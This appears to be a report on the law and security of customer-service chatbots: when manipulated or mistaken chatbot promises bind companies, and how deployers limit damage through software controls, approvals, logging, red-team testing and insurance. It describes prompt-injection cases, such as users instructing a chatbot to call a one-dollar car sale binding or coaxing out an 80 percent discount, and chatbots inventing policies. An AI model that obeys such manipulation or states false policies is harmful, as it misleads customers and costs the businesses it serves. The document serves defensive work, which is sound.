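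The parties also disagreed about whether Smith had properly alleged that he relied on the promise. His formal complaint said that he had relied on the chatbot and explained why, but not what he had done as a result. He added that detail only when Substack asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying that the chatbot's assurances had led him to file a police report, which he later withdrew. He said this had wasted his time and a phone call, and caused him distress.

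The judge could not count facts missing from the complaint, but did consider whether to let Smith add them. Those facts would not have been enough, because the doctrine requires substantial effort or expense. Some of the chatbot's assurances also came after the police report, so they cannot have caused it. Smith had already had three chances to state the claim, and the judge dismissed it permanently.

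Smith would have had the same problems if an employee had told him that Substack answers all complaints, so the ruling is weak evidence about chatbots in particular. DLA Piper still wrote in June 2026 that no American court seemed to have decided a case like the one in Hamm.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence on what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far others were at fault. A user's manipulation of the chatbot could be relevant to all three.

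### How a chatbot could make a contract

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. In American law, an offer is a statement that would justify another person in thinking that their agreement will complete the bargain. Its terms must be definite, and each side must give something in exchange, such as money or a promise.

A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract. Nor can it strictly be an agent, which is a person who acts for someone else. Helms and colleagues, lawyers at an American firm, say it can still be an "instrumentality", a tool through which a company makes contracts. They borrow an example from a standard summary of American agency law. A man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop, which sends him the bill. When the dog starts going without being sent, the man still has to pay, because the shopkeeper could not tell these trips from the ones he ordered.

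However, the customer must have good reason to think that the company lets its chatbot make deals. Helms and colleagues compare this to apparent authority, a rule that binds a company to what its representative agrees if the representative seemed to have permission, even if they did not. Whether they seemed to have it depends on how the company presents them. If the kitchenware shop invites website visitors to ask the chatbot for its best price, a customer can reasonably believe that it may grant discounts, even if the system prompt forbids them. That belief is harder to justify if the shop describes the chatbot as a tool for tracking orders.

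Apparent authority comes from the company's conduct, so a user gains little by getting the chatbot to claim that it has authority. The Watsonville chatbot, for example, called its one-dollar offer legally binding only because a user had told it to.

Hinojosa argues that courts should apply apparent authority to customer service chatbots. The company chooses the chatbot, sets its limits and can monitor it, while customers cannot tell which of its promises the company has authorised. If the company were not bound, it could save on staff and leave its customers to pay for the chatbot's errors. Hinojosa answers the objection that this would discourage innovation by pointing out that companies are already responsible for junior employees and automated checkouts. The argument is strong for customers who believe the chatbot's promises, but much weaker for those who have reason to doubt them.

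The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes another theory, under which a company that lets an AI system make contracts is openly offering to deal on whatever terms the system proposes. This avoids having to ask what a program intended. Taken literally, though, the theory would bind the company even to a bargain that a user had manipulated, unless some other rule released it.

### Knowing that the other side has made a mistake

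The company's most obvious defence is the rule that a party who knows of the other's mistake cannot take advantage of it. The leading case on automated systems, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), shows that the rule is narrower than it sounds.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight cut its pricing software off from outside market data, and the exchange's list of orders thinned out. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when market data was too scarce. The exchange's software automatically bought ether for two other customers at the best price available, and thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

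A majority of the judges held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Under the ordinary rule, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about one of its terms and the other side actually knows this. In Singapore, a court may also set a contract aside if the other side merely should have known, but only if that side behaved unconscionably. A mistake about background facts does not make a contract void under the ordinary rule. The judges cited an English case in which a company settled a claim after getting a date wrong. The settlement stood even though the other side had noticed the mistake and said nothing.

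The majority considered the two customers' assumption that the exchange would work properly a mistake about the background, not about the price. B2C2 had also not known of any mistake. Since no human saw the trades in advance, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known between writing the software and the time of the trades. The programmer had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm, not to exploit other people's errors. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what was obvious to a reasonable person, according to the Singapore Law Review.

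The majority tied the test of the programmer's knowledge to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. But a shop's customer normally reads the chatbot's offer before accepting it, so a court could ask what the customer knew.

It is harder to say whether the shop has made the right kind of mistake. A customer could argue that the shop, like the buyers on Quoine's exchange, was wrong only about how software would behave. The shop could reply that it never meant to charge the price its chatbot quoted, and that this is a mistake about a term of the contract. The shop's argument is stronger if it gave the chatbot a price list. If it left the chatbot free to negotiate, its position would be closer to that of the buyers, whose orders accepted whatever price was available.

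### Two articles from the United Nations

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, proposes a more direct rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It adopted the model law in July 2024. A model law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it.

Under Article 7, an action by an automated system belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. An unexpected result alone does not change this. The official guide stresses that the article does not settle liability. Other law determines the legal consequences of the action.

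Article 8 deals with unexpected actions, and countries may leave it out. In the text that UNCITRAL adopted, the other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions are met:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The guide adds that a company can use the article to deny that any contract exists. Relying on the article also lets the company avoid arguing over whether a mistake concerned a term or the background.

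Manipulation helps a company prove the second condition but may make the first harder to meet. Someone who spends an hour getting a chatbot to offer an absurd discount probably knows that the shop does not expect it. But a shop that puts a chatbot online in 2026 does so after three years of news reports about users manipulating chatbots. Gilbert + Tobin similarly object that reasonableness is an uncertain standard when "the unexpected is to be expected of AI".

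A court could answer this by looking at the particular deal. The kitchenware shop can reasonably expect that someone will get its chatbot to write a poem or a Python program, without expecting the chatbot to sell the entire stock at a fifth of the price.

### Four customers

Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware shop's chatbot whether they can return an opened pan within 60 days. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and the customer buys the pan. This resembles Moffatt's case, and the customer has a good claim for misinformation if the shop refuses the return. They may also have a contract claim, because they paid for the pan after the chatbot stated the terms. Article 8 would not help the shop, because many shops accept returns for 60 days and nothing about the answer suggested an error. A customer who asked after buying the pan would have a much weaker case, because the answer could not have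 led them to buy it.

The offer from BMW Toronto's chatbot was mistaken but plausible. UCDA's *IS AN AI CHATBOT AN OMVIC SALESPERSON?*, an article from an association of Ontario car dealers, argues that the offer produced no contract. The customer responded by asking for more, which in law was a counter-offer and so a rejection of the original. The dealership then withdrew the offer before the customer accepted it. The association adds that Ontario law requires a written and signed contract, and that the chatbot was not registered with the province's regulator, as a human salesperson must be.

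The association's account leaves out the chatbot's reply that the higher figure "sounds reasonable" and its proposal to complete the deal that afternoon. The customer could argue that this accepted the counter-offer, so the withdrawal came too late, but it could equally have been encouragement to come in and talk. Either way, the dealership would probably win because a signature was required. A misinformation claim would also have been difficult, because the salesperson phoned so soon that the customer had little time to spend money relying on the offer.

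The hardest case is the British shop whose customer spent an hour talking its chatbot up to an 80 percent discount. Haggling is legal, and a shop can be bound by a sales assistant who gives in after an hour of it. The case depends mainly on whether the customer honestly believed that the chatbot was allowed to negotiate. Someone who types a discount code into the comments after the checkout has refused it has good reason to suspect that the shop did not authorise it. The shop could also argue that the order was only an offer, which the owner was free to refuse. Even Hinojosa, who wants companies to answer for their chatbots, calls the case more straightforward because of how the customer behaved.

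The conversation log would be important evidence in such a dispute. If it shows a customer asking for a discount and politely pressing for a better one, a court might well sympathise with the customer. A user who tries flattery or made-up instructions looks more like someone who knows that a direct request would fail.

The one-dollar Tahoe is an easier case. Helms and colleagues see "almost no chance" that a court would enforce a deal with a chatbot that the customer had told to agree to everything. They compare it to a 1999 case in which a man failed to make Pepsi give him a fighter jet shown as a prize in a television advertisement. The Tahoe customer knew that the dealer did not expect the sale, as any reasonable person would have. They think the chatbot might have formed a valid contract if a customer had offered the full list price.

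No court is known to have decided whether to enforce a bargain that a user got by manipulating a chatbot, so the lawyers' confidence about the Tahoe rests on comparisons with other kinds of case.

### What disclaimers achieve

Many companies put a notice beside the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. The Hangzhou court counted such warnings in the developer's favour. The Hamm court was not convinced by a related argument, that consumers know AI makes errors and will check what it tells them. It found no evidence for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust. That ruling concerned what the public generally knows, so a prominent notice might carry more weight.

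A general warning is also weak because customers cannot tell from it which answers are wrong. They would have to check everything elsewhere on the website, and the Canadian tribunal saw no reason why they should. Hinojosa goes further and argues that courts should not let a company rely on standard disclaimers at all when it presents a chatbot as its official customer service.

A company's warning may also fall outside the contract. A risk statement on Quoine's website said that the company might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but its main terms said that completed orders were irreversible. The Singapore judges held that none of its documents gave Quoine the right to cancel.

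Helms and colleagues recommend stating expressly that the chatbot has no power to bind the company. Such a statement should work better against a contract claim than a general warning, because it affects what a customer can reasonably believe about the chatbot's authority. It would do little for a company whose chatbot gives false information about refunds or doctors' qualifications, since legal claims over such statements do not depend on a contract. Helms and colleagues also suggest making customers acknowledge a warning before the chat begins, but admit that this could defeat the purpose of the chatbot.

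A specific notice is most useful against someone trying to manipulate the chatbot. If the kitchenware shop states above the chat window that only prices shown at the checkout are valid, a visitor who spends an hour negotiating a discount will find it very hard to claim they thought the shop had agreed.

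## What deployers can do

A shop decides which of its systems its chatbot can use, and that decision largely determines how much a bad promise can cost. Official security advice focuses on this decision, on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed. The shop cannot retrain the vendor's model, and a notice above the chat window will not stop the chatbot from making a bad promise.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a language model to a "confused deputy". This is a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the post argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so an organisation can only make manipulation less likely and less harmful. The post advises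 organisations to plan for whatever an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the chatbot uses. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be wrong for the job.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists, and gives seven measures to limit the damage. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of its list of risks, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advised assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do. NIST had already warned, when it released an earlier edition of its report on attacks, that developers have no foolproof defence. In January 2026, NIST also outlined plans for security controls for organisations that adapt and use generative AI.

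### Tests and judgement

Experiments strongly support the assumption that some manipulation will succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, for example, adaptive attackers broke 12 defences. The advice to put checks outside the model needs less testing, because a database account without permission to change prices cannot change them, whatever a customer types, as long as the permissions were set correctly. Much of the remaining advice is expert judgement.

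According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of OWASP's 2026 ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Prompt injection came first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP explains this by saying that security teams work hard to stop such attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, and some victims are also unlikely to report attacks to a vulnerability database, such as a shop owner who has just cancelled a fraudulent order. But the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

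The incident data is more useful for judging two other risks. Voters considered giving a model too much power a serious risk, and the incidents supported that view. This entry rose from sixth place to third. The two rankings differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. A shop should therefore probably spend at least as much effort on wrong answers to honest questions as on attempts to trick the chatbot.

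The main measures below are ordered roughly by how little they depend on the model following its instructions. The last two do not restrain the chatbot.

| Measure | What a fooled chatbot can still do | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software controls prices, discounts and refunds | Promise a discount that the checkout will refuse | How software permissions work |
| Staff approve large commitments | Mislead the person approving | Judgement |
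| Software copies policy text from its source | Pick the wrong passage, or misdescribe it | Judgement and past incidents |
| The system prompt narrows the role | Anything its tools allow | Tests with fixed prompts |
| Classifiers screen messages and replies | Anything the classifiers miss | Tests, mainly on weapons |
| Staff review logs | Anything, until somebody notices | Judgement |
| A notice identifies the chatbot | Anything | Judgement |

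### Leaving money to ordinary software

When a customer asks for a refund, a chatbot with tools writes a request, such as a £40 refund on a particular order, and the shop's software carries it out. The software can first check that the customer has logged in, that the order is theirs, that the return period is still open and that the refund is no more than they paid. With these checks, if someone gets the chatbot to request £400 on a £40 order, the software will reject the request.

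OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the system that would carry out a request should check it first. A chatbot that recommends products should use a database account that can read the product list but cannot change it or see anything else. OWASP also warns that a developer may try out an extension and leave it connected, or install one to read messages without noticing that it can also send them.

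David C, drawing on an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, says that a model should have only a person's own privileges while it is processing that person's text. An anonymous visitor to the kitchenware shop can look up prices but cannot create discount codes, so the chatbot serving that visitor should not be able to create them either. Meta's support chatbot broke this rule because it could reset passwords for people who had not proved that the accounts were theirs.

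The software also needs to get its facts from somewhere other than the chatbot. If it relies on the chatbot to confirm that a customer has logged in, anyone who can manipulate the chatbot can get past the check. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests of AI agents, reports that OWASP's new edition recommends rechecking the details of each sensitive request when it is executed.

### Approval and policy text

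OWASP recommends that a person approve any action with serious consequences before it is carried out. The approver should see the order, the amount and the customer's own messages, because a customer who has misled the chatbot has probably distorted its summary too. OWASP gives no figures for how often approvers catch manipulated requests, and people who approve hundreds of ordinary requests may stop reading carefully. If 1 percent of a shop's 200,000 monthly conversations led to a two-minute check, the checks would take about 67 hours of staff time a month. The shop would do better to reserve them for large amounts.

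Wrong answers about policy need a different measure. Deployers can have the model choose which paragraph of the returns policy answers a question, then have software copy that paragraph into the reply unchanged. The model may choose the wrong paragraph, but the quoted text will be a real policy, unlike Cursor's invented one-device limit. OWASP's 2026 edition also recommends basing answers on authoritative and current sources, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A link alone is not enough. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

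### Measures that depend on the model, and records

OWASP's first measure against prompt injection is a system prompt that sets out the chatbot's role and limits and tells it to ignore attempts to change them. McCauley and colleagues' tests support this, since models obeyed strongly worded rules more often. About one message in 15 still succeeded, even though nobody had adapted the messages to the new wording.

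The system prompt is also a bad place for secrets, since users can often extract it. If the kitchenware shop's prompt allows discounts of up to 15 percent, customers may learn to hold out for 15 percent.

Classifiers can catch some of what the model misses, but the best-tested ones are designed to detect content about weapons rather than discounts. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, and against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Ordinary software works better where the forbidden content has a predictable form. It can search each reply for prices and percentages and hold back the reply if any of them do not match the shop's current offers, though it might miss a discount written in words, such as "four-fifths off".

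David C also recommends recording the model's inputs and outputs and every tool request. Attackers usually need several tries, so a series of refused requests can warn staff early. In the British shop's case, an alert after the third refused discount could have brought in a member of staff long before the hour was up. Limits on the number of requests give staff more time to notice a problem. OWASP's 2026 edition adds spending caps, because a few very long requests can cost more than many short ones. A cap would also limit the bill if someone connected a coding tool to the chatbot, as Dezendorf did with Chipotle's.

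The shop should also tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Giacomelli did not know this when "Quinn" offered to buy back the BMW. Customers who are told may check an important answer before relying on it. The notice does little to prevent manipulation, because people who set out to trick a chatbot already know they are talking to one.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A shop's chatbot has 200,000 conversations a month, and in 0.1 percent of them, or 200, the customer tries to manipulate it. If 5 percent of those attempts succeed, the shop has ten successful manipulations a month. Suppose the chatbot can create working discount codes, and each success produces an 80 percent discount on an £8,000 order. The shop's exposure is

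10 × 0.8 × £8,000 = £64,000 a month

This is the value of the discounts, and the loss depends on what the shop paid for the goods. If it paid £5,000 for the goods in each order and sells them for £1,600, it loses £3,400 an order, or £34,000 a month. It also loses the profit from any customer who would have paid the full price.

A model twice as resistant to manipulation would halve the exposure, to £32,000. But the shop does not control the number of attempts. If someone posts a working method on a forum and attempts rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of conversations, exposure rises to £640,000 at the original success rate, and copied methods may well succeed more often.

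If only the checkout system can issue discount codes, the shop loses no money directly, however many attacks succeed. The chatbot may still promise ten customers an 80 percent discount, leaving the shop with embarrassing screenshots and perhaps a dispute. A shop that wants its chatbot to offer discounts can have the checkout limit each one to £50, which limits the direct loss from ten successful attacks to £500.

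The chatbot's ordinary mistakes may still cost more. If it gives a wrong answer about returns in 0.5 percent of the same conversations, that is 1,000 wrong answers a month. At an average of £5 each, they would cost the shop £5,000, and restricting discount codes would not reduce that.

### Testing before launch and after updates

OWASP recommends regular simulated attacks that treat the model as an untrusted user. The shop can start by testing its software without the model, with a tester sending the requests that a chatbot under an attacker's full control might send, such as an 80 percent discount, a refund on a stranger's order or a refund larger than the purchase. The software should refuse every one. These tests are inexpensive and should give the same result each time.

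The second set of tests uses the finished chatbot, with its system prompt, tools and filters. Testers should include people who did not build it, and they should be free to change their approach after each refusal and continue over many turns. They can try to get the chatbot to make a false promise, do unrelated work or give dangerous advice. They should also ask ordinary questions taken from customer emails and compare the answers with the organisation's policies.

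Deployers can easily overrate a test in which no attack succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, 300 independent attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no successes. In the worked example, a 1 percent rate would mean two successful manipulations a month. The testers may also be less inventive than the customers. Respan, which profits from such tests, advises companies to list separately anything they did not test, so that nobody mistakes it for a pass. For detailed procedures, it refers them to two free OWASP publications, the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide.

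The shop should repeat the tests whenever the model, system prompt or tools change. DPD's chatbot swore at a customer the day after a system update. Chang and colleagues found that even models trained on identical data had somewhat different weaknesses, so a prompt that failed against the old version may work on the new one. The old test prompts will show whether an earlier fault has returned, but testers need to write new ones too. Guo and colleagues found that a model could resist nearly all fixed attacks and still fail against people who adapted their attacks. If the vendor lets customers choose when to change versions, the shop can finish testing before it switches.

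### When a screenshot spreads

The shop should decide before launch who can switch the chatbot off, including at weekends, and how customers will then reach a person. DPD stopped its chatbot's swearing by disabling only the AI part of its chat service.

The shop should next find the conversation in the logs. A screenshot may be fake, or may leave out the messages in which the user told the chatbot what to say. The shop can tell from the full log whether the user manipulated the chatbot or asked an honest question, and should keep the log in case of a legal dispute.

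If the user manipulated the chatbot, the shop can briefly explain what happened and fix any tool that gave the chatbot too much power. Publishing a confident claim about the success rate, as Fullpath did, invites people to test it. If the customer asked an honest question, other customers may have received the same wrong answer. Staff should search the logs for those customers, send each a correction and compensate anyone who has already spent money because of the error.

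Cursor's public correction is a good model for how to word one. Its co-founder admitted the chatbot's error, wrote "We have no such policy" and confirmed that customers could use several machines, PYMNTS reports. The correction came too late to stop the invented rule from spreading on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News. A company can reply faster if it has already decided who may speak for it. The company should then make the failed conversation a permanent test, which the chatbot should pass before it goes back online.

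### Insurance

Since May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed cover for court claims over AI errors, developed by the start-up Armilla. According to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, the policy pays out only if the chatbot performs worse than the insurer initially expected, so one mistake is not enough. For example, the chatbot might give correct information 85 percent of the time after starting at 95 percent. The law firm Browne Jacobson describes the cover as designed for a decline in performance over time.

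Armilla's insurance policy is poorly suited to prompt injection. The company said it would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. A customer who talks a chatbot into a discount usually exploits a weakness that was there from the first day, so the chatbot's performance has not declined. If the shop honours the discount, it also has no lawsuit to claim for.

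Other policies may cover less. Some technology policies for professional errors cover AI, but a broker told the Financial Times that one with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI-related losses. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three versions, which between them exclude bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. These exclusions matter most to a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice or defames someone. A discount the chatbot shouldn't have offered causes only financial loss, which general liability insurance usually doesn't cover anyway.

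The insurer Berkley's exclusion is more relevant to a bad promise. It excludes claims over almost any use of AI, including AI-generated communications, from policies for professional errors and directors' liability. In July 2026 Insurance Journal reported that nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt such exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead.

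Before selling insurance, Armilla assesses the model and estimates how likely its performance is to decline. Chaucer, one of the Lloyd's insurers, said it would refuse systems it judged too prone to breakdown. Records of test results and error rates should therefore help an applicant. The applicant should also ask whether the policy covers a single wrong answer, deliberate manipulation by a user, and money the applicant pays without being sued.

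### Whether tight limits make a chatbot useless

Companies install chatbots to save staff time, and a chatbot that passes every request to a person saves very little. Van hamme accepts in *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks* that removing a model's capabilities may limit what an application can do. There seem to be no good public measurements of how much usefulness companies lose this way.

How much is lost by limiting a chatbot depends on the kind of limit. Honest customers lose almost nothing when the refund rules move into ordinary software, because they can still ask in plain language and get their money within seconds. Staff approval is slower, but only for the requests that need it. A company gives up more if it wants the chatbot to negotiate or make exceptions for unusual cases, because fixed rules handle these badly. It can let the chatbot grant concessions up to a cap and send larger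 ones to staff. If the business depends on giving the chatbot unlimited discretion, David C's warning about choosing the wrong job for a language model applies.

Limits on conversation are harder to justify. A kitchenware chatbot that refuses every question not about a listed product will turn away someone who wants to convert ounces to grams for a recipe. A shop can measure the effect of tightening the system prompt by comparing how many customers get what they need without staff help before and after the change. It can also accept some failures if the checkout controls the prices and a spending cap limits the computing bill. Under those conditions, occasionally writing a Python program for a user costs the shop very little, and preventing it may not be worth turning away customers with cooking questions.
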